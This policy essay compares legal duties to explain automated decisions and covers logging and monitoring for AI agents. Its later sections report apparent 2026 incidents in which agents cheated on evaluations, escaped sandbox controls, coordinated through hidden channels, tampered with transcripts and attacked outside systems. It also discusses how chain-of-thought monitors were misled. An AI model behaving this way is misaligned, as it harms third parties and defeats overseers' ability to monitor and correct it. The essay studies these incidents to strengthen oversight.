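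The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it cited trade secrets. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation and use it to contest the decision, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that the agency could tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

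That suggestion is close to what the disability claimant wants to know, which is whether records from his private clinic would make a difference. The Court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court, not the company, then decides how much the person may see. Unlike the rule for control orders, the ruling sets no explicit minimum, or gist, that the person must always receive.

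The customer in Vienna had only a small phone contract at stake, but she got the same right as someone whose bank has refused a mortgage. The claimant could fare worse, because the agency can argue that its decision is not solely automated if an official reviews each recommendation before the benefit ends. The Court limited this argument in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), holding that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The claimant could therefore argue that the model's recommendation is effectively the decision if officials almost always follow it, but he would need evidence of how often they disagree.

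Article 22 can thus give people a clearer right to an explanation when less is at stake, because agencies are more likely to let software decide minor matters alone and to involve an official in serious ones. A resident refused a parking permit by software might have a clear right to an explanation of its logic, while a man who lost his income after a five-minute human review would have to argue for one. Canada avoids this problem because its rules also cover decisions that officials make with the help of software.

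### The EU's list of high-risk systems

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets its threshold by how a system is used. Article 6 and Annex III list high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, credit, migration and law enforcement. The list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits, which covers the disability case. It does not include ordinary parking permits.

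A provider is whoever develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name. Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does only something limited, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for an assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself, but must document it and show the documentation to the authorities on request. A listed system always remains high-risk if it profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things like their health or work performance. A model that judges whether a man is fit for desk work would almost certainly count as profiling, so the welfare agency's supplier could not use this exemption.

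For high-risk systems, the Act requires transparency to both the deployer and the person affected. Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives the person affected a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of Annex III system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even when an official took part in the decision, which closes some of the gap left by the GDPR, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

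The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus and published only nine days before that date, postponed most of them.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 6(3) and 13, for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2028 |
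| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 on its wording, though its effect before December 2027 is doubtful |

The doubt arises because the amended Article 113 postpones the sections that classify and regulate high-risk systems, while Article 86 is in another chapter. Read literally, the right to an explanation already exists, but it belongs to people affected by high-risk systems, and the provision that makes a system high-risk doesn't yet apply. A claimant who invoked the right today would have to persuade a court that Annex III can identify those systems without that provision, and the agency would have the easier argument.

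Public authorities may have even longer, until 2 August 2030, to comply with the high-risk requirements, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's account of the Commission's proposal. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk, and it has until August 2027 to issue final ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

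### Refusals of credit in the United States

American lenders must explain credit refusals to consumers whether the application is for a $500 store card or a $400,000 mortgage. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require the lender to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. These requirements were in place long before lenders or anyone else used language models.

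The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and does not let it leave out a principal one. It suggests a method for lenders that use a points system. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and reports the factors on which she fell furthest behind. With invented figures:

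| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt compared with income | 15 | 35 | 20 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 24 | 4 |

This lender would name her debt and her time in the job, but it would not have to explain why either counts against an applicant. The method works because the points determine the result and the lender can read them. A language model that reviews a loan file has no such list of points, so a lender using one would need another way to find out which facts mattered, such as rerunning the application with one fact changed.

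The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, told lenders in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that they must give specific reasons even when they use an opaque algorithm, and that ticking the nearest reason on a sample form was not enough if it did not reflect the real one. The Bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The circulars had only interpreted the law, so the statute and Regulation B still require specific and accurate reasons, but lenders have less official guidance on how to produce them with AI.

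Colorado's 2024 AI statute, SB 24-205, extended the idea beyond credit. Its threshold was a "consequential decision", one with a material effect on access to things such as work, housing, insurance, health care or essential government services. If an organisation used a high-risk system in refusing someone, the statute as enacted required it to state the principal reasons, how and how much the system contributed, and what kinds of data the system processed. Legislators postponed the statute from February to June 2026, then addressed the subject again in SB 26-189, which also uses a single threshold rather than a graded scale.

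### France's condition for relying on an algorithm alone

In France, a public body must be able to explain an algorithm's decisions if it lets the algorithm make them without a human. In decision 2018-765 DC, the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld a provision that let public bodies base individual decisions solely on algorithms, because of the safeguards attached. The body must tell the person that it used an algorithm. She can appeal, and whoever decides the appeal cannot rely on the algorithm alone. The body must also control the system well enough to explain to her, in detail and in a form she can understand, how it used the algorithm in her case.

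The court concluded that a public body cannot rely solely on an algorithm whose principles it has to keep secret, or solely on one that revises its own rules without the body's control and approval. A language model that stays fixed after training doesn't revise its own rules, but the welfare agency would still struggle to explain in detail how the model had handled one man's file. If the agency couldn't explain this, an official would have to make the decision. The rule on secrecy resembles the choice that English courts gave the Home Secretary in control order cases, to disclose the material or stop relying on it.

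French law also covers cases in which an algorithm only helps make the decision. On request, the public body must disclose how far the algorithm contributed, what data it processed, and the parameters and any weights it applied to the person's situation. The duties therefore increase with the algorithm's role, whatever the stakes. In Germany, by contrast, section 39 of the Administrative Procedure Act can excuse an agency from giving reasons in routine cases when automatic equipment issues the decision.

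Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022) emphasise in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* that French and European provisions give many different meanings to explaining an algorithm. An agency in Paris that complied with one provision could not assume it had complied with the others.

### Steps and cliffs

| Rule | What triggers the explanation | What the person can get |
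|---|---|---|
| Canada, Level I | A score of up to 25% | A general account of the system |
| Canada, Levels II to IV | A higher score, and a denial or regulatory action | The reason, the principal factors behind the output, and how officials used it |
| GDPR | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision with such an effect, based on a listed high-risk system, that she considers harmful | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
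| US credit law | A refusal of credit or similar adverse action | The specific principal reasons |
| France | A public body's decision based solely on an algorithm | A detailed account of how the algorithm applied to her case |

Under the AI Act, a person has the full Article 86 right if the system is above a single threshold and no such right if it is just below. Canada's scale makes the change more gradual because different duties begin at different levels. If a department wrongly rates a Level III system as Level II, a human no longer has to make the decision, but the department must still provide an individual explanation. A small difference in score can still change the requirements abruptly. A system with 84 points scores just under 50% and may make decisions without a human, while one with 87 points scores over 51% and needs a human to decide.

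More levels also mean more boundaries to argue about, and a department that scores just above one has a reason to revise its answers to get below it. American credit law largely avoids this problem because a refusal, which the applicant knows about, triggers the lender's duty to explain, so nobody has to estimate the stakes in advance. Lawmakers could require a basic individual explanation for every refusal, even of a parking permit, and keep the scoring for expensive duties such as outside review. That rule would miss some harms, such as selection for a fraud investigation, so lawmakers would have to name those in the law.

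The rules differ as much in enforcement as in wording. A European can complain to a data protection authority, which can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for violating people's rights of access. American borrowers can sue. French law voids a public body's decision based solely on an algorithm if the body fails to mention the algorithm. Under the AI Act, authorities can fine a provider that misclassified a system to escape the high-risk rules. Canada's directive has the most detailed scale but the weakest remedy for the person affected, who must rely on ordinary judicial review.

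Even a strong right can be slow to use, and a man without income could not wait as long as the customer in Vienna did over a €10 phone contract. She won before the Austrian data protection authority and then before a court, but the city's enforcement office refused to enforce the decision. She had to start new proceedings, which led to the 2025 ruling.

### Accuracy without proof

None of these rules requires a reasoning trace to be faithful to the model's computation or gives the person affected a right to the raw chain of thought. The Court of Justice said that a description of every step would be the wrong kind of explanation.

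Several of the rules nonetheless require the explanation to state accurately what influenced the result. American credit law is the clearest, because the lender's reasons must match the factors it actually used and include the principal ones. The GDPR, as interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, requires an explanation of the principles actually applied, and Canada's draft requires one of the factors that led to the output. A letter that cited the March report but omitted the gap would probably fail all three standards. Article 86 of the AI Act is weaker, because the agency could describe the model as having reviewed the file, name the March report as the main element of an official's decision, and argue that it had explained enough.

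The rules are weakest in checking whether an explanation is true. A lender can copy a language model's explanation of its own decision into a notice and sincerely believe it. In Arcuschin and colleagues' loan experiment, such a notice would have cited the applicant's debt and left out the effect of her religion. Regulation B does not require the lender to rerun her application before sending the notice. In Canada, outside experts assess a department's documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs", according to the Government of Canada's guide, so they could also miss such an error.

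The rules also don't require more proof as the stakes rise. A lender must give equally accurate notices for a store card and a mortgage, but it needs no better evidence that the mortgage notice is accurate. Canada could change this most easily, since it already assigns impact levels and sends systems to outside experts before launch. It could add a row to Appendix C requiring departments to test a sample of individual explanations at Level II and the explanation for every denial at Levels III and IV.

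## What should be disclosed when AI agents act rather than decide cases?

Under Canada's directive, the GDPR and American credit law, people get an individual explanation because a decision has affected them. An AI agent freeing storage space on a company's servers makes no decision of this kind. It might take 2,000 steps in an afternoon as it lists files, compares dates, moves archives and deletes old logs, and one of those steps might delete the production database.

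Administrative law assumes that someone can stop and write reasons. If an engineer spent two minutes reading a justification for each of the 2,000 steps, she would need 67 hours to review one afternoon's work. It is also unclear who the company would owe the reasons to, since the customers whose records are in the database don't know the agent exists. Reasons given after the deletion may help an investigator, but they won't restore the records. Nobody would have called the job high-stakes when it began, because the company only wanted more disk space.

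The law on timing does carry over to agents. *Goldberg v. Kelly* required a hearing before welfare payments ended, and the same reasoning supports making an agent stop before an action that nobody can undo. Canada's questionnaire already requires departments to say whether a system's effects are reversible, but they answer for the system as a whole, and for an agent the question has to be answered for each action.

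### One command among 2,000

Suppose at step 400 the agent turns off the nightly backups to save space. An engineer could turn them on again the next morning. At step 900 it deletes the old backup copies, which does no harm while the live database exists. At step 1,500 it mistakes that database for an abandoned test copy and prepares to delete it. If it had done this at step 300, the company could have restored the database from a backup, but now it can't. Whether an action is reversible can depend on everything the agent did earlier, so the company needs a record of every step, including the routine ones.

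Each log entry should show the command, the system it ran on, the permission it used and the result, as well as the instruction the agent was following and its source. The company should also keep the chain of thought if the developer gives it access to the raw text. Nobody will read most of these records, but the company should keep them all because nobody knows in advance which ones will be needed. Airliners record every flight for the same reason, though almost none crash.

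Before the deletion, the agent should have to produce a short statement of what it will delete, why nobody needs it, which backup would restore it and who authorised the deletion. The statement is useful mainly because software can check each part without relying on the agent, for example by looking up whether customers used the database in the past hour and whether a backup exists. If a check fails, the command should wait for an engineer.

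| When | What the company needs | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | Command, target, permission, result, source of the instruction, chain of thought | An automated monitor, immediately |
| Before a serious action that nobody can undo | A statement of the target, the grounds, the backup and the authority, with a separate check of each | An engineer, if a check fails or the possible loss is very large |
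| After harm or a near miss | The complete record | Investigators, including some from outside the company |
| After customers lose data | A plain account of what they lost and how | The customers |

The pause should depend on how much the company or its customers could lose, as well as on whether the step can be reversed. If irreversibility alone triggered it, engineers would have to approve every email, since emails can't be unsent, and they would soon approve them all without reading them. The stakes therefore still matter, but they are the stakes of a single step, which nobody may have foreseen when assigning the task.

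### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. The agents were mostly trying to cheat on their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

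OpenAI had intended most of these agents to work alone, but they found an unauthorised way to exchange messages. In the first message, left during a training run on 12 May, an agent asked others for a missing file. Two months later, agents were using a similar channel to coordinate an attack on another company.

This sequence counts against any rule that records reasoning only for tasks labelled high-stakes in advance. The July tests might have been labelled high-stakes because they involved hacking, but a manager could also have rated them low-stakes because the test environments were supposed to be sealed off. The run in which an agent asked for a missing file would have been even less likely to get the label, and without it the early evidence would have been lost.

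OpenAI had kept the reasoning and later used it to work out how the behaviour had developed, but nothing was monitoring it at the time. OpenAI's monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI says its present monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Davies and Bearman say, more cautiously, that it would likely have done so.

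Some caution is reasonable, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour. A monitor should do well on an incident that was used to improve it, so this result would not count as evidence of monitorability under Li and colleagues' definition.

An alert also has to reach someone who can act on it. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed after repairs. OpenAI has since connected its monitors to alerts that page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, it expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would have been quick enough for an intrusion that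 lasted days but far too slow for the database, so the command itself has to be held before it runs.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It no longer relies on predicting which tasks will turn dangerous. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, the monitoring requirement covers all work with tools. When OpenAI released Astra, it also began monitoring customers' use of the model with tools, which it said required significant computing power.

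Capability and access to tools are better triggers for disclosure than a task's label, but they would miss some dangerous agents. Deleting a database takes little skill, and a company might give a cheap, older model an administrator's password. For companies that use agents, the trigger should therefore include what the agent has permission to do.

The incident also shows why the record should include the source of an instruction. One agent hesitated over an action because it was unauthorised. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorisation in its reasoning. If the database agent states that someone approved the deletion, the checking software should confirm that the approval came from a person authorised to give it.

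### What Anthropic's models wrote

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems during hacking exercises, all built by the same outside partner. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. A label based on expected consequences would have been badly wrong, because the people running the exercises thought the models couldn't reach any real systems.

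Anthropic needed the stored records to find these cases. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth had happened in January, but Anthropic identified it only in August, among transcripts its first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from work unrelated to security, and found nothing else as serious. It could not have made that search if it had kept reasoning only for tasks considered dangerous.

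Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so such an exercise can affect the outside world even when no barrier is broken.

Anthropic at first trusted the models' stated reasoning too much. In July, it explained that Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise because Claude falsely believed that they were. Claude had written this many times in its reasoning. In September, after running experiments on the transcripts, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

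The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a real company's database. Its chain of thought repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in its reasoning about 1% of the time.

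Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the harmful plan. Adding signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the reasoning acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead with the plan about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from following the same plan.

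Like the engineers' test of the disability file, these reruns suggest a gap between the stated reason and the actual cause. The model's excuse was that it was in a simulation, but weakening that excuse did not change what it did. If a rule had required Mythos 5 to give reasons before publishing the software, the model would probably have written that no real person could be harmed. Someone reading only that statement might have let it continue.

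Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In its reasoning, the model correctly identified its target as a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. One of the model's actions probably deleted a real user's record from the company's live systems. In reruns, the model acted against the company 69% of the time, and further evidence that the company was real barely changed that rate. A notice that access was forbidden reduced it to about 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

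The database agent might wrongly conclude that the database is a test copy, or it might know that the database is live and wrongly assume that it has permission to delete it. A statement that covered only what the agent believed about the database, or only what it believed about its permission, would miss the other error.

The timing of a check also matters. Anthropic added a reminder to the Mythos 5 transcript that only the systems named in the task were within its scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Instructions given at the start of a 2,000-step job may therefore have little influence by step 1,500. This is a good reason to put the check right before the deletion, although the test used a reminder from a user, not a statement that the agent has to write.

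### Monitors with and without the reasoning

Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. One of these monitors reads transcripts after the event.

| Incident | What the after-the-event monitor would have done | Actions that a separate check would have blocked before they ran |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions, or about 50% with the reasoning removed | 66% |
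| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | 55% |
| Internal research model | Flagged the incident, largely because the model had written about the harm | 7% |

Mythos 5's reasoning made the monitor worse, because its claims about a simulation led the monitor to classify the activity as permissible. But the monitor probably needed the internal research model's reasoning to detect that anything was wrong. A company could run its monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raised an alarm. This would produce more false alarms, but the company would not have to guess whether the reasoning was helping or misleading the monitor.

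Of these tools, the check that approves or blocks each action before it runs is the closest to what the database needs. But it would have blocked few of the internal model's actions, possibly because that run looked so much like an ordinary exercise. A check that relies on a model's judgement of what looks normal should not replace simply looking up whether customers are using the database.

The January incident suggests that an agent's repeated attempts to stop are also worth reporting to a person. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abandon it, but a fault in the testing software prevented it from stopping. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a third party's system. Any engineer who had seen those attempts could have ended the run.

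### Protecting the record and reading it

A record of an agent's actions is unreliable if the agent can change it. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated misrepresented parts of what the agents had done, because the agents had tampered with them. The tampering was small in scale, but it shows that a separate system should write the log and that the agent should not have permission to alter it. This is especially important for an agent that clears storage space, since old logs are the kind of file it is supposed to delete.

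The researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Roughly 1,200 agents took part in the exchange, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers could not read all the material themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

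One agent's reasoning often would not have explained its actions. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. If several agents share the work on the company's servers, the log has to connect their messages. Otherwise, an investigator might find the agent that ran the deletion but never learn which other agent had told it that the database was a test copy.

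Different readers need different things from the record. Hugging Face, the main victim, needed to know which of its systems the agents had entered and what they had taken, so that it could repair the damage. It had no immediate use for hundreds of pages of reasoning. The public and other developers were more interested in why the agents had behaved this way. They got some of the evidence, but OpenAI cited intellectual property and limited METR to thirty verbatim extracts from the chains of thought. METR paraphrased some other passages.

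METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder reports that these would cover how an agent's reasoning developed, whether the agent deceived anyone and what in its training caused the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner. It is also investigating Anthropic's incidents under an initial eight-week agreement that gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

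### Five indicators for each model

Before it deploys an agent, the company with the database also needs to know how far it can rely on the agent's written reasoning. Davies and Bearman propose that developers report five indicators for each model, quarterly or with each release. The indicators follow from five conditions for useful monitoring: the model needs to write out its reasoning, the text is readable, the text reflects the model's computation, a monitor can use it to catch harmful behaviour, and reading it adds to what the monitor learns from the model's actions.

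| Indicator | What the developer would provide | Score out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party access and architecture | Raw chains of thought and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders | 22 for access, 17 for architecture |
| Naturalness | A rating from 0 to 4 of how easily a person can follow the text | 18 |
| Faithfulness | Results from several kinds of test | 19 to 20 |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor | 19 |
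| Uplift | How much better a monitor performs when it can read the chain of thought | 16 |

The indicators came from 21 candidates, which Davies and Bearman drew from research papers, developers' disclosures and other sources. Each candidate received one to five points on each of five questions: how much it would reveal, whether a method of measuring it exists, whether outsiders could verify it, how easily a developer could collect it, and how likely developers were to agree to report it. The highest-scoring candidate for each condition usually became the indicator. Davies and Bearman added architecture because a model might still write a chain of thought while doing much of its reasoning outside it.

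The scoring was fairly informal. One author assigned the points, a co-author of the original version reviewed them, and about ten other researchers commented on the leading candidates. Only the top and bottom of each scale had definitions. Davies and Bearman therefore call the exact rankings indicative.

That matters for reports of real incidents in which a monitor had failed, which scored 18, one point behind detection rates in tests. The reports lost points partly because few established methods exist for measuring them, and Davies and Bearman expected developers to resist releasing the information. After the incidents of 2026, there is a good case for asking for both incident reports and detection rates, since Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of behaviour as serious as that of Mythos 5.

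Davies and Bearman also audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three fully reported uplift and only partly reported the other four indicators. A partial mark could mean a company had tested only one kind of task, or had published summaries instead of raw data. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting the full set is feasible. This is probably right for the test results, but letting outsiders verify a model's architecture would require companies to share some of their most sensitive information.

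Uplift is the difference in performance between a monitor that sees both an agent's actions and its reasoning and one that sees only the actions. For the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's figures would give an uplift of about minus 49 percentage points, because the monitor flagged 1% of the actions when it saw the reasoning and 50% when it didn't. An average across scenarios can hide a result like this. Davies and Bearman want developers to test a scenario with biased reasoning and to report each scenario separately. The company with the database could then see that its monitor might do better without the agent's reasoning.

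The proposal leaves out whether a developer's monitor runs on all the relevant work. Incomplete coverage was OpenAI's problem in July. A developer could publish excellent detection rates while leaving the monitor off where it was most needed. Adding a sixth figure, the share of tool-using work that the monitor covers, would help fill this gap.

These disclosures describe a model rather than its use, so they would be the same for an agent that organizes photographs and one that can delete a company's records. A deployer can use them to judge how many further checks it needs, but they do not replace those checks. They also do not force a developer to fix anything. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor but still released it.

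### What the law asks of frontier developers

California was the first American state to pass a law specifically on the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Under the law, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill, large developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects employees who report violations. The main duties listed in the analysis do not include keeping an agent's reasoning or showing it to anyone.

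New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March brought the act closer to California's law. But New York gives developers 72 hours to disclose an incident, while California gives them 15 days.

According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance, an incident report in New York must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The last item is well chosen, because the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was one OpenAI had never released. But a developer could supply all four items without disclosing any of the model's reasoning, or even having kept it. The state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to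 make rules under the Act, so it might be able to require more.

Short reporting deadlines also help only if someone notices the incident. Anthropic could not have reported its January case within 72 hours or 15 days, because it did not find it until August. A duty to keep agents' records and search them regularly would make the reporting duty more effective. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) raises a broader doubt about whether a disclosure law can adequately address catastrophic risks, and describes California's regime as foundational but limited.

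The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that this threshold, like similar ones elsewhere, attaches duties to training and none to inference, when the trained model is run. An agent's capability depends partly on inference, including how long it reasons and which tools and memory it has. Two companies could run the same model, one as a chatbot and the other with the power to delete databases, and the threshold would apply to both in the same way.

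Governments could regulate models in use with technology that mostly exists already. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or control such models, and found that major providers already had the commercial technology for fifteen. These methods work best when the company running the model cooperates, and none would be adequate against a highly capable state determined to get around them. They also raise more serious privacy problems than overseeing training does. A complete log of the storage agent's work could contain customers' names, messages and payment details, so a law requiring companies to keep such logs would also have to limit who could open them and for how long.

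## Do explanations improve decisions, and what do they cost?

Logs, reruns and individual letters take time that officials could spend reading files more carefully. That time is well spent if explanations lead to better decisions, help people catch bad ones, or at least persuade those affected that the process was fair. Researchers have tested all of these effects in experiments, but few of the experiments varied the stakes.

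### Writing reasons before deciding

Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, gave serving Chinese judges a case about a woman who drove after three robbers to get her handbag back. She hit their motorcycle, and one of them died. The judges had to decide whether this was legitimate self-defence or manslaughter, and choose a sentence. Some also read that she was a government official and that the money in the bag was a bribe. This should have made no difference to their decisions, because a separate trial would deal with the bribe.

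Early results from 145 judges showed that it made a large difference to those who decided straight away.

| What the judges did first | Average sentence, bribe not mentioned | Average sentence, bribe mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.74 years | 2.04 years |
| Wrote down reasons | 0.62 years | 0.96 years |
| Waited at least a minute | 0.65 years | 0.98 years |

When judges wrote their reasons first, the difference shrank by about three-quarters. But each group had only 20 to 27 judges, and the reduction was borderline statistically significant. In another case, about a waiter who stole from his co-workers, some judges read that he had a recent conviction, which legally justified a longer sentence. Writing reasons left the conviction's effect on sentences almost unchanged, so it seems to have weakened an improper influence without weakening a proper one.

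Liu's exercise differed from an ordinary statement of reasons. In the manslaughter case, Liu asked for the arguments for each possible verdict, whereas a letter ending a benefit defends a single result. Waiting a minute reduced the difference in sentences about as much as writing did, which suggests that the improvement came from thinking about the case. Liu also had some judges delegate the writing of reasons, much as judges leave opinions to their law clerks, and found that this reinforced their biases. Nevada's referees would delegate in a similar way.

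Reasons that judges write after deciding may only cover up a bias. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) found that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify a result influenced by irrelevant facts. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experiments, also distinguishes reasons written before a decision from those written after it. A duty to send reasons with a decision doesn't control when the official writes them. The welfare agency could control the timing by hiding the model's recommendation until an official had written down the case for ending the benefit and the case for continuing it.

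### Answering to someone else

Psychologists have studied more broadly how people's judgement changes when they know they will have to justify a decision. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed when this pressure reduces errors of judgement, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. According to Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, people who expect to answer for their judgements may estimate probabilities more realistically and take contrary evidence more seriously. They may also become defensive, keep investing in failing projects, or give weight to uninformative details.

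Whether a duty to explain improves decisions depends largely on who the decision-maker answers to. In a simulated meeting with advertising professionals, *Do the Right Thing* found that accountability could lead managers to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, even if other information was more accurate. A welfare official whose supervisor wants to cut spending might respond to a duty to give reasons by writing better arguments for ending benefits.

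It also matters whether people answer for how they decided or how the decision turned out. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combined nine experiments with 1,080 participants and found no significant difference overall. People who answered for their process did better by 0.96 standard deviations on simple tasks, a large effect, while those who answered for results did better by 0.48 on complex tasks. But the findings varied widely within each type of task, all the experiments took place in laboratories, and the paper lists identical group sizes for two unrelated experiments, which looks like a mistake.

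A duty to give reasons is a form of process accountability, so these results are a little discouraging for anyone who expects fuller reasons to help most in hard cases. Holding people accountable for both process and results may work better. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* found that forecasters in a tournament who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered for process alone. But forecasters eventually learn what happened, whereas no later event will show whether the disability claimant was entitled to his benefit. The closest substitute for a known outcome is to have a second official decide some of the same files without seeing the first decision.

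The nine experiments also provide little evidence about stakes, because they compared kinds of accountability and the later analysis sorted their tasks by complexity rather than by stakes. One of the tasks rated most complex was predicting the popularity of certain telephones.

### Whether people think the decision was fair

People often see an automated decision as less fair than the same decision made by a human. In *Bridging the human-automation fairness gap*, Henning and Langenbach tested whether giving reasons helps, using three public decision-making scenarios and 4,250 participants. Reasons made both human and automated decisions seem fairer, and sufficiently individualised reasons largely closed the gap between them.

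Reasons may matter less to people than winning. In experiments Engel describes, participants' support for a court ruling depended most on the result. The judge's style of reasoning made no measurable difference to people who liked the result. Those who disliked it accepted the ruling more readily if the judge acknowledged that the losing side had a point. A letter to the disability claimant might therefore seem fairer if the agency took his account of his pain seriously before explaining its decision against him.

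The letter about the March report would probably seem fairer to him than a form letter, even though it gives the wrong reason. Perceived fairness matters because people who feel badly treated may stop cooperating with an agency even if it treated them correctly. But an agency that measured only perceived fairness could improve its score without correcting any decisions.

In *Governing Algorithmic Decisions*, Waldman and Martin (2022) asked people to judge the legitimacy of public decisions described in short scenarios, which varied in the importance of the decision, the safeguards and the errors involved. People saw algorithmic decisions as more legitimate when there was human oversight, even when significant errors were likely. The effect was larger for important decisions, such as parole. This suggests that people want more protection as the stakes rise, but also that an official's presence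 can reassure them without making the decision more accurate.

### Catching a model's mistakes

An official who reviews a model's recommendations should follow the right ones and reject the wrong ones, but people find this very hard. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) collects experiments in which accurate advice did not lead to accurate decisions.

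| Task | Advice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting deceptive hotel reviews | From a system that was right 86% of the time | 53.9% correct with the advice, 55.5% without it |
| 181 recruiters assessing 44 job candidates | From a system that was right either 75% or 85% of the time | Recruiters with the better system made worse decisions |
| Consultants solving a business problem | From GPT-4, a 2023 model | Answers 23% worse than those of consultants without it |

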